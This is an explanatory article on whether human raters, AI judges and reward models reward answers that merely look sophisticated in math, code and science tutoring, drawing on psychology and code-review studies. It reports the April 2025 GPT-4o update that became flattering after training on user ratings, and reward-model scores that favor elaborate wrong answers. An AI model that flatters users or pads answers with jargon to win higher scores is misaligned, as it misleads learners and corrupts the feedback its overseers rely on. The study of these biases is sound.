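# Rewarding Answers That Look Sophisticated in Mathematics, Code and Science Tutoring

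## What does it mean to reward an answer for looking sophisticated?

Companies train AI assistants and tutors partly on judgments of quality. A person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training shifts the assistant toward the kind of answer that gets picked. This is useful when nobody can write down an exact rule for a good answer, which is true of much of what people ask. But judges can pick answers for poor reasons, and the assistant learns from those choices too. One poor reason is *apparent sophistication*, meaning features such as jargon, notation or extra structure that make an answer look expert without making it more correct or useful. If judges favor these features, a student who asks for help with algebra may get a proof too dense to follow, and a programmer who asks for a small function may get several classes. In the worst case, judges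 pick an impressive answer that is wrong.

### Two pairs of answers

Take a student who asks for a proof that the product of two consecutive integers is always even. One tutor answers in a sentence: of any two consecutive integers one is even, and an even number times any integer is even. Another tutor writes this:

> Let φ: ℤ → ℤ/2ℤ be the canonical ring homomorphism. For any n ∈ ℤ we have φ(n(n + 1)) = φ(n)(φ(n) + 1). Since ℤ/2ℤ = {0, 1}, and 0·(0 + 1) = 0 and 1·(1 + 1) = 0, it follows that n(n + 1) ∈ ker φ = 2ℤ.

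In words, we replace every integer with its remainder on division by 2, try both possible remainders, and see that the product always leaves remainder 0. The proof is correct, but it is the same proof, since the two remainders are the cases "n is even" and "n is odd". The difference is that the student now has to know what a ring homomorphism and a kernel are.

Code offers the same choice. To reverse a string in Python, a programmer can write `s[::-1]`, which reads the string backwards. Or the programmer can write this:

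```python
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod

class ReversalStrategy(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def apply(self, text): ...

class SliceReversal(ReversalStrategy):
    def apply(self, text):
        return text[::-1]

class StringReverser:
    def __init__(self, strategy):
        self.strategy = strategy
    def run(self, text):
        return self.strategy.apply(text)

StringReverser(SliceReversal()).run("hello")
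```

It works, and the only line that reverses anything is `return text[::-1]`.

Much complexity is justified. Remainders are the natural tool for showing that n² + 1 is never divisible by 3. If n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, then n² + 1 leaves 1, 2 or 2 respectively. The one-line string reversal puts accents on the wrong letters when text stores each accent as a separate character after its letter, so a program for such text needs a longer function. A function that takes input from strangers may need error handling, and a program that must switch between several ways of reversing text might even need the class hierarchy. *Needless complexity* is therefore complexity that one could remove without losing correctness, required generality or performance. Because this definition depends on what is required, nobody can tell whether the hierarchy is needless without knowing what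 the program is for.

Researchers study the preference with *matched pairs*, which are two answers to the same question that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The pairs above don't isolate one feature well, because the elaborate version is also much longer, and a judge who picks it may simply like long answers. For this reason, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats length, list formatting and jargon as separate features and aims for jargon pairs of roughly equal length. One example starts with a plain sentence about exercise helping to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". The paper describes the danger of such jargon as a "superficial impression of expertise".

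A confident tone is also easy to confuse with sophistication. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of model outputs, and found that assertiveness distorted people's marking of errors and that people preferred the more assertive outputs. Education researchers have another term, *seductive detail*, for material in a lesson that is interesting but irrelevant to what the student is there to learn, such as an aside about Gauss introducing the notation for remainders in 1801.

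### From a judgment to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to reward an assistant's answers. Raters choose between answers, and their recorded choices are called *preference data*. Engineers use this data to train a *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single number, a score, for any answer. The assistant then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human preferences.

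The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices to scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

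Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that are alike except that one has extra notation, and they choose the one with the extra notation 60% of the time. The best-fitting score difference d satisfies σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model then adds about 0.41 to an answer's score for its notation, whether the raters found the notation helpful or were merely impressed, because the formula uses only their choices. Even a small preference can matter, since training can enlarge it by repeatedly moving the assistant toward whatever scores higher.

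Real preference data shows a milder tilt toward jargon. In 2,500 comparisons from a collection used for many leading open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, that is a gap of about 0.18, generously assuming that the answers differed in nothing else.

Two measures describe how a trained reward model treats such a feature. Its *skew* is the share of matched pairs in which it prefers the answer with the added feature. Its *miscalibration* is the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. A skew above one half is not necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature too, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the model's skew with the human one. Miscalibration is limited because it measures disagreement with people, who can be wrong.

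Lambert estimates that a human choice costs a dollar or more and a choice by an AI model less than a cent, so many developers use an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. The wording of the prompt may itself lead the judge to reward answers for looking sophisticated. An influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, lists "depth" and "level of detail" as criteria alongside accuracy and helpfulness, but also instructs the judge to ignore length. On a naive reading, the class hierarchy has more depth and detail than `s[::-1]`. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and much bias. If that is right, a judge's preference for jargon would not average out as a developer collects more of its verdicts.

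Some tasks don't need a judge because a mechanical check can supply the training signal. This *checkable reward* can come from unit tests, a known final answer or a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Plain and elaborate solutions get the same reward, so a judge's taste doesn't affect it, but needless complexity isn't penalized. Useful complexity can also go unrewarded. Lambert's example for code is a very short function that computes Fibonacci numbers by calling itself twice. It passes three tests, the hardest of which asks for fib(10), but it would make about 40 billion calls for fib(50). A slightly longer function with a loop needs about 50 steps, yet both get the same reward unless somebody adds a test for speed.

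Such checks mostly can't assess explanations. A program can confirm that a tutor's final answer is 77, but not that a fourteen-year-old could follow the working. To judge qualities like this, developers sometimes write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for an AI judge to apply one by one. This limits the judge's discretion, but a prompt in Lambert's book for writing science-question rubrics lists both depth of reasoning and clarity, which can conflict.

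### Three comparisons

Experiments on this subject compare different kinds of answers, and a result from one kind does not carry over to another. The string example can illustrate all of them if we add a small error. In Python, `text[:0:-1]` looks much like `text[::-1]` but drops the first letter, so "hello" becomes "olle".

Suppose first that both answers are correct. A judge who prefers the class hierarchy to the one-line version makes no factual error, and the choice may even be sensible if the judge guesses that the program will grow. But the class hierarchy has lower *legibility*, which is how easily a reader can follow and check an answer.

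If the slip is in the hierarchy instead and the one-line version is correct, the judge has to choose between a simple correct answer and an elaborate wrong one. Only this comparison tests the strong claim that judges favor complexity over correctness. It needs a baseline, because a judge who overlooks the slip in the hierarchy might also have overlooked it in a single line. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 30% of pairs when both answers are plain, and in 45% when the wrong one is elaborate, elaboration accounts for the 15-point difference, but the judge still picks the correct answer in 55% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer.

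When both versions contain the slip, neither is correct, so a steady preference for the hierarchy shows the effect of elaboration alone. Such pairs occur in training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that every answer on offer may be wrong. For a judge who grades answers one at a time, a related measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. If that rate is higher for elaborate wrong answers than for plain ones, elaboration is hiding errors from the judge.

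*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions for reward models, gives one reward model's scores for three one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat both alive and dead. The correct account mentions quantum superposition and scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and scored 4.47. The wrong sentence with a further clause, "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the empty clause raised it by 0.19. If the scores are read on the Bradley-Terry scale, the long wrong answer would beat the short correct one about 54% of the time.

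This is one example, chosen to illustrate a problem, and Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to length. The benchmark as a whole varies length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, but not jargon. Its "hard" pairs compare a correct answer with a wrong one in a richer style, so the bias points "against" correctness, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) puts it. These pairs make the comparison that the strong claim needs, but for a related feature rather than jargon itself.

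### Why tutoring is a hard case

Learners ask a tutor because they do not yet know the subject, so the person who rates the answer is often the person least able to check it. A programmer, by contrast, can check a doubtful function by running it.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners catch a chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants had an online textbook, web search, and a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus for using it. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the institute where Li teaches, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and their accuracy on the practice problems was 25 to 30% when they met errors, compared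 with 60 to 66% in a group that met none. Some participants checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already believed, which doesn't work for learners whose beliefs about the topic are false or who have none. The planted errors were not especially elaborate, so the study leaves open whether jargon makes errors even harder to catch.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a model that invented birds and fishes in a question about owning dogs or cats. Students can spot that error more easily than a wrong explanation in convincing words, which the study treats as the greater concern. For example, some feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories have none.

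Even when every explanation is sound, a learner's approval is an uncertain guide to learning. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practice setting up equations for fencing problems. Participants whose feedback included an explanation rated it 0.45 standard deviations more effective than those who saw only the correct answer, yet they did not reliably score higher on the following test. Higher ratings did accompany better learning in one group, whose AI tutor led them to the answer through questions. On questions like those they had practiced, they outscored the groups that only read explanations, and they also rated their feedback higher. Learners also seem to notice something when a tutor is unreliable. In a trial of mathematics tutoring, *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) found that learners rated feedback as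 less useful the more errors the AI made in it.

Ratings of this sort can be used directly in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained in part with a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The model became markedly more flattering, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes together and acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. The problem in that case was flattery, and the users were not mainly students, but a student's thumbs-up for an explanation that merely sounded expert would enter training in the same way.

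## Are people impressed by technical material they cannot check?

The worry about a student's thumbs-up is based on the assumption that people think better of a text when it contains technical material they can't check. Psychologists tested this assumption years before ChatGPT, with results that seem to conflict. In some experiments a meaningless equation or an irrelevant remark about the brain raised readers' opinion of a text, while in others needlessly long words lowered their opinion of the author.

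### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish researcher who moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 American adults who had a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 for about five minutes' work.

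Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers from good journals and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia's Torres Strait. The other was about how a criminal record affects the prospects of black and white job seekers. Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a final sentence stating that a mathematical model, given as an equation, "is developed to describe sequential effects". The equation came from a 1984 paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

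Each participant's score was their rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the one without it. Half the participants saw the equation in the food-sharing abstract and half in the job-seeking one, so any difference in quality between the two papers cancels out when the scores are averaged. The ranges below are calculated from the standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | Approximate 95% range |
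|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation impressed readers overall, but it had no detectable effect on those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The average gain was modest, a little over a fifth of the standard deviation of these differences. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among participants who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

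Eriksson's study does not establish whether mathematical training itself protects people, because people choose their own degrees and those who choose mathematics may differ in other ways. The study also used a single equation, and the largest gain comes from 31 people.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Far more research exists on a similar trick, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation of behavior. Most of it builds on a 2008 study led by the psychologist Deena Weisberg. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Each kind came with and without a remark about the brain.

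One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions of both explanations attribute the curse to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". Even if this is true, it locates the curse in the brain without explaining why it happens.

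*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results of the 2008 study, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience led novices to rate bad explanations higher, and taking a class in the subject didn't prevent this among the students. The experts didn't rate bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, and they rated good ones lower.

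The remarks about the brain also made the explanations longer, and readers may simply like longer explanations. To separate the two effects, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) wrote long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience, for *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. On a scale from −3 to 3, neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent. Quality had about three times as much effect as either, with bad explanations averaging −0.13 and good ones 0.58. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, readers also like explanations that list more causes or attach an empty label to the thing they explain.

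Weisberg and colleagues then asked whether the appeal lies in technical vocabulary. Some participants read explanations with simple terms such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others read versions full of terms like "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". Both sets averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for explanations with no neuroscience, so the jargon added nothing to the effect of mentioning the brain. Readers may like explanations that involve the brain, whatever words they use, which is a reason for caution in treating these studies as evidence about jargon in general.

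In the experiment closest to how raters judge AI answers, participants saw a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and picked the more satisfying one, or said that they were equal. They picked the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Putting neuroscience in only the bad explanation therefore reduced choices of the good one by about 12 percentage points compared with putting it in neither, and by about 20 compared with putting it in both. When only the bad explanation had neuroscience, the choice resembled one between a simple correct answer and an elaborate wrong one, except that the bad explanations were empty rather than false. Participants still picked the good explanation about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing among the three options.

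Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the difference between plain pairs and mixed pairs was small enough to be due to chance. Some undergraduates said they chose an explanation because it mentioned parts of the brain, while another participant objected that it "just states where the processing is occurring".

A meta-analysis, which Väth and colleagues cite, pooled 60 such experiments on laypeople from 28 publications. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.31. It drops to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments, and it may be smaller still, because small studies that found nothing seem to be missing from the published record. Two of the breakdowns bear on AI raters:

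- The effect was 0.28 in experiments where each participant could compare material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 where each saw only one kind. In one experiment, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when it came after the plain version, and not at all when it came first.
- Among experiments of the second kind, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28, but raised agreement with what the text claimed by only 0.09. People can like an explanation more without being much more inclined to believe it.

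### Two replications

Every year from 2008, Väth and colleagues had biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rate one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation during a lecture on good scientific practice. The pooled ratings of 887 students, on a scale from −2 to 2, do not match the original pattern. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored −0.04 without and 0.07 with. Although they were not neuroscience experts, the students rated the good explanation lower when it included irrelevant neuroscience. But the experiment used only one of the 18 explanations, and results varied a lot between years.

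The follow-up was a preregistered online study, with its plan published in advance. It used all 18 findings and had 430 participants, from people with no high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Participants at every level rated good explanations above bad ones, though by a surprisingly small margin. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, which agrees with the 2008 result. The expertise scale starts with general education and ends with careers in neuroscience, so we can't tell which of the two protects people from being swayed.

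The online study did not detect the larger boost for bad explanations than for good ones that was also found in 2008. One change in the materials might have weakened the effect. Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in its own sentence, and Weisberg and colleagues had already suspected that this makes its irrelevance easier to see.

A broader claim has less support. In 2016 Emily Hopkins and colleagues reported that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, whatever the field. If so, irrelevant chemistry should make a biological explanation more appealing, just as irrelevant neuroscience does for a psychological one. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed because the effect of adding the more basic science was not significant (p = 0.376).

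That attempt is weak evidence. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) includes it among 176 replications that graduate students ran during a ten-week course at Stanford, usually online and on a small budget. About half succeeded. The failed attempt also did not clearly detect that people prefer good explanations to bad ones (p = 0.062), which was one of the strongest results in the original. A study that does not clearly detect a large effect may well miss a smaller one, so the wider claim is in doubt but not refuted.

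### Needlessly long words

Most students seem to believe that difficult language impresses readers. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then ran five experiments and found that this had the opposite effect.

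In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, some read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and some read a version with a third of those replacements. He combined each decision with the student's confidence in it, on a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance. The originals averaged 0.67, the versions with a third of the replacements −0.17, and the versions with all of them −2.1. Long words did not detectably help either weak or strong essays.

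A thesaurus makes clumsy choices, so the inflated essays may have been worse for that reason. The next experiment avoided this problem by comparing two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Readers of the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, both when they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) and when they did not (4.7 against 4.0). But the plainer translator may have been the better one. Oppenheimer therefore used a thesaurus to replace long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. The author's rated intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80, when it should have fallen if mechanical replacement were to blame for the earlier result.

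Oppenheimer attributes this to *processing fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. On this account, readers notice that they are struggling and judge the author less intelligent. If so, anything that makes reading harder should lower the author's rated intelligence, and a hard-to-read font did, from 4.50 to 4.04. In the last experiment, readers got an essay from a printer low on toner, so the source of the difficulty was obvious, and ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer thinks readers knew the faint print wasn't the author's fault and overcorrected for it.

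The samples were small, between 27 and 85 people, and the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer reports the main test of the first experiment as significant at the 0.05 level, but his figures imply a p-value of about 0.09. For the translations, the p-value is about 0.06. The correlation between complexity and admission ratings in the first experiment is significant at the 0.05 level. That experiment is also the only one in which a formal test linked the effect to difficulty of reading. Still, the results for personal statements, philosophy and sociology all went in the same direction. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, a later experiment with 650 participants, also supports the idea that hard words put readers off. Jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined the terms, and people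 engaged less with the topic as a result.

### Why do the results differ?

Any of three differences might explain why Eriksson's and Oppenheimer's results conflict. Eriksson added one sentence to a readable abstract, while Oppenheimer made whole texts harder to read. Eriksson's participants judged a piece of research, while most of Oppenheimer's judged a person. Stanford students could probably work out what Oppenheimer's long words meant, but a reader without mathematical training can't tell that an equation is meaningless.

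In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tested the effects of jargon in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The first three varied whether jargon was added to the text or replaced plain words, and participants rated separately how satisfying and how comprehensible an explanation was. These experiments also varied how much the explanation explained. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing candy can result in visible light. In the version with added jargon, "charged leptons collide" and the light takes "the form of electromagnetic waves". A complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that can come out again as visible light.

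The table shows how much jargon changed ratings on a seven-point scale. The three values closest to zero are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
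| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Explanations were about 0.3 points less satisfying in every row when jargon replaced plain words than when it was added to them. Some of that difference may be due to length, because the versions with added jargon were longer. But whether an explanation was circular or complete made more than twice as much difference, and it determined whether jargon helped. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when it replaced plain words, which clearly made them harder to understand. So people do not always judge a difficult text to be worse, although a simple reading of Oppenheimer might suggest that they do. Still, jargon did not make up for having no explanation. Complete explanations in plain words averaged about 4.4 for satisfaction, and circular ones with added jargon averaged about 3.5.

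Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In a further experiment, jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, which partly explained why readers found them more satisfying. Readers did not need to know the terms, since jargon still made the explanations more satisfying when the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the invented word "dryholysis". This advantage shrank by 0.41 points once readers had tried to answer a follow-up question that could not be answered from the circular explanation.

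The distinction between judging a text and judging its author does less to settle the conflict. Cruz and Lombrozo also asked how expert the source seemed, and jargon raised that rating for circular and complete explanations alike. In Oppenheimer's experiments, by contrast, harder words made readers rate the writer as less intelligent. Perhaps specialist terms suggest expertise while needlessly difficult nontechnical words suggest pretension, or perhaps people separate expertise from intelligence. Both explanations are guesses, because none of these experiments varied both the kind of word and the kind of judgment. A good tutor has to be both knowledgeable and understandable, but McCarthy and Keil found in *Jargon Jinx* that children do not properly combine the two when judging teachers.

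There is better evidence that expertise protects people. Eriksson, the 2008 neuroscience study and the online study by Väth and colleagues all found that irrelevant technical material impresses experts less. The protection seems narrow, since scientists from other fields still fall for irrelevant neuroscience. These studies all compared people who already differed in expertise. Eriksson's study did not attempt a direct test, which would be to teach mathematics to a random half of a group and then show everyone the nonsense equation. Expertise might also explain the conflict with Oppenheimer, who suggests that the students marked complex texts down only because they understood the words and made the effort to reach the content. No experiment here tested that suggestion directly.

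Eriksson's result still doesn't fit the pattern Cruz and Lombrozo found. The abstracts came from well-regarded papers and were not circular, so adding an equation should have done little to improve readers' opinion of them. An abstract leaves out most of a study, so readers may have taken the equation as a sign of rigor in the parts they couldn't see.

### What carries over to paid raters

The people who rate AI answers resemble the participants in these experiments, many of whom were paid online workers judging short texts quickly and often outside their own field. Raters who choose between two answers see both, and seeing both strengthened the neuroscience effect to 0.28 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve and the effect carries over unchanged, the version with irrelevant technical material would win roughly 58% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. That is not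 far from the 54.4% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for jargon in real preference data.

The effect may be smaller for raters than it was in these experiments. Raters can often look things up, and the paid workers in the direct-choice experiment were less swayed than the undergraduates. The question a developer asks may also matter. Irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction much more than it raised agreement, so a rater who has to say whether an answer is correct may resist it better than one who only says which answer is better. None of these experiments measured learning, which research on seductive details studies.

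Hiring experts should help only if their expertise matches the question. A historian with a doctorate who rates answers about linear algebra is in the same position as Eriksson's humanities graduates, and a chemist who rates answers about the brain may be too.

The effect of jargon also depends on the quality of the answer. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that language models could default to jargon if they learn that people respond to it. In their experiments, though, jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and it made them harder to understand. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, jargon would raise an assistant's scores mainly when its answers explain very little.

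## Do programmers and code reviewers prefer complicated code?

Software projects rely on experts to judge code every day, so they are a good place to look for people who are not easily impressed. On GitHub, the most popular site for developing software together, an author proposes a change to a program as a *pull request*, and other developers review it. As Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, reviewers comment on the change as a whole or on single lines, and the author revises it until they accept it or turn it down. They look for bugs, security holes, bad design and code that is hard to understand. If they accept the change, somebody merges it (adds it to the program). At Google, one reviewer's "looks good to me" is enough by default, though some changes need further approvals.

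Unlike paid raters, code reviewers have to work with the code they approve. A rater who prefers a class hierarchy for reversing a string never sees it again, but a reviewer who accepts one may have to fix it a year later.

### Measuring complexity

The best-known measure of complexity in code is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a program. Take a function that works out the price of a museum ticket:

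```python
def price(age, member):
    cost = 10
    if age < 18:
        cost = 6
    if member:
        cost = cost - 1
    return cost
```

We can draw this as a graph. The nodes are stretches of code that always run together, and the edges are the possible steps from one to the next. There are five nodes: the opening lines up to the test of age, the line that sets the cost to 6, the test of membership, the line that subtracts 1, and the return. There are six edges, because each test has two exits and the two lines that change the cost have one exit each. For a single function with E edges and N nodes, cyclomatic complexity is

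$$M = E - N + 2 = 6 - 5 + 2 = 3$$

Counting the yes-or-no decisions and adding one is quicker and also gives 3. The function has four possible routes, but only three are independent, because the route for a child who is a member combines steps from the other three. Code with no loops or conditions scores 1.

Other measures are length, the number of modules (self-contained parts such as functions and classes), and nesting, which is how deeply blocks of code sit inside other blocks. Nesting can change while cyclomatic complexity stays the same. If we moved the membership test inside the age test, so that only children got the member's discount, the function would still score 3, but the reader would have to keep two conditions in mind at once.

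None of these numbers measures whether complexity is needless, so reviewers have to judge that themselves. The class hierarchy for reversing a string has no branches, so each of its methods has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the same as `s[::-1]`. It does stand out for having 13 lines instead of one and three classes, but a sensible design for a program that needed them would stand out too. According to Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers, the software community is good at measuring the complexity of code but less good at understanding whether that complexity is necessary.

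### What reviewers ask for

Google tells its reviewers, in published guidelines that Advinans' *What to look for in a code review* reproduces, that code is usually too complex if readers can't understand it quickly. It asks them to be "especially vigilant about over-engineering", which means making code more generic than it needs to be or adding functions that the system doesn't need yet. They should encourage developers to solve the problem they have now and leave future problems until they arrive. Google also warns that most systems become complex through many small changes, so even small additions matter. A reviewer who followed the guidelines would object to the class hierarchy unless the program already had to reverse text in several ways.

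People don't always follow norms like this one, and a company has little reason to write such a rule unless its developers are tempted to over-engineer.

Oliveira and colleagues read 2,401 review comments that developers wrote in 2020 on 363 open-source Java projects. They judged that 42% of the comments were about making something easier to understand. Among comments on executable code, leaving out documentation and messages, the share was 33%.

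The team then looked more closely at 385 of the comments about understanding. The most common complaints were about documentation (22.3%) and badly chosen names (20.3%). Another 18.2% were about complex, long or unsuitable logic, and 13.2% were about unnecessary code. A typical logic problem is the expression `map.keySet().size() > 0`, which a programmer can replace with `!map.isEmpty()`. Together, complaints about logic and unnecessary code make up almost a third of this sample, which corresponds to about 13% of all review comments. Four popular code checkers have rules for less than 30% of the problems, so they would have missed most of what the reviewers noticed.

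Code authors accepted 83.9% of reviewers' suggestions for making code easier to understand, compared with 66.0% of other suggestions. This difference doesn't prove that they cared more about clarity, because renaming a variable is less work than fixing a design. By the study's counts, they acted on about 77% of the complaints about logic and 84% of those about unnecessary code. Developers later permanently reversed only two of the 323 accepted improvements to clarity.

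*How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) covers 370 readability improvements from 284 merged pull requests, and its taxonomy lists "simplify" as one of their purposes. Because the study included only improvements that reviewers had accepted, it can't show how often reviewers ask for such changes.

These results make it hard to believe that reviewers generally like complicated code. They are weaker evidence about how much needless complexity gets through, because comments record what reviewers objected to, not what they let pass. The comments that were not about understanding may also include requests for more generality, which Oliveira and colleagues did not count separately. Reviewers also disagree about what is simple. In one project, a reviewer asked the author to replace an `if` statement with a one-line conditional expression to make the code more readable. In another, a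 reviewer asked for the reverse.

### Choosing between two working programs

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to preference data in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python snippets, each pair solving the same problem, and hired 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering to say which snippet they would choose in their daily work. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

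Each pair differed along one of four axes: commenting, modularity, readability or complexity. For commenting and modularity, the team took existing code with few comments or no modules, had a language model write the opposite version, and checked the result by hand. For readability and complexity, people had written both snippets. "Complexity" here means how fast running time and memory use grow with the size of the input, not how complicated the code is. The short Fibonacci function that calls itself twice is far more complex in this sense than the longer one with a loop. An expert who prefers low complexity may therefore be choosing the more elaborate code.

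Mokhova and colleagues show the experts' preferences only in a chart, without percentages, but they report how much the experts disagreed. The table gives the average difference between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| Axis | What differs between the snippets | Average difference between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Few or many comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | One block of code or several modules | 1.81 |
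| Complexity | Growth of running time and memory | 1.67 |
| Readability | Score on a formula for ease of reading | 1.49 |

Two people choosing at random among the six options would differ by 1.94 on average, so on comments the experts disagreed about as much as random raters would. The smaller differences on the other axes may reflect some agreement, or may only mean that experts avoided the extreme options. Either way, professional programmers do not share a strong preference for more or less structure. If a developer collects one expert's vote on each such pair, the result depends largely on which expert rated it.

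The disagreement makes sense if the right choice depends on the project. The team's survey of 25 software engineers before the experiment confirmed that project and company requirements influence all four properties. The raters in the experiment had a short description of the problem but no project. Each pair also came with a label stating which snippet had more of a property, such as comments, so some experts may have judged by the label more than the code.

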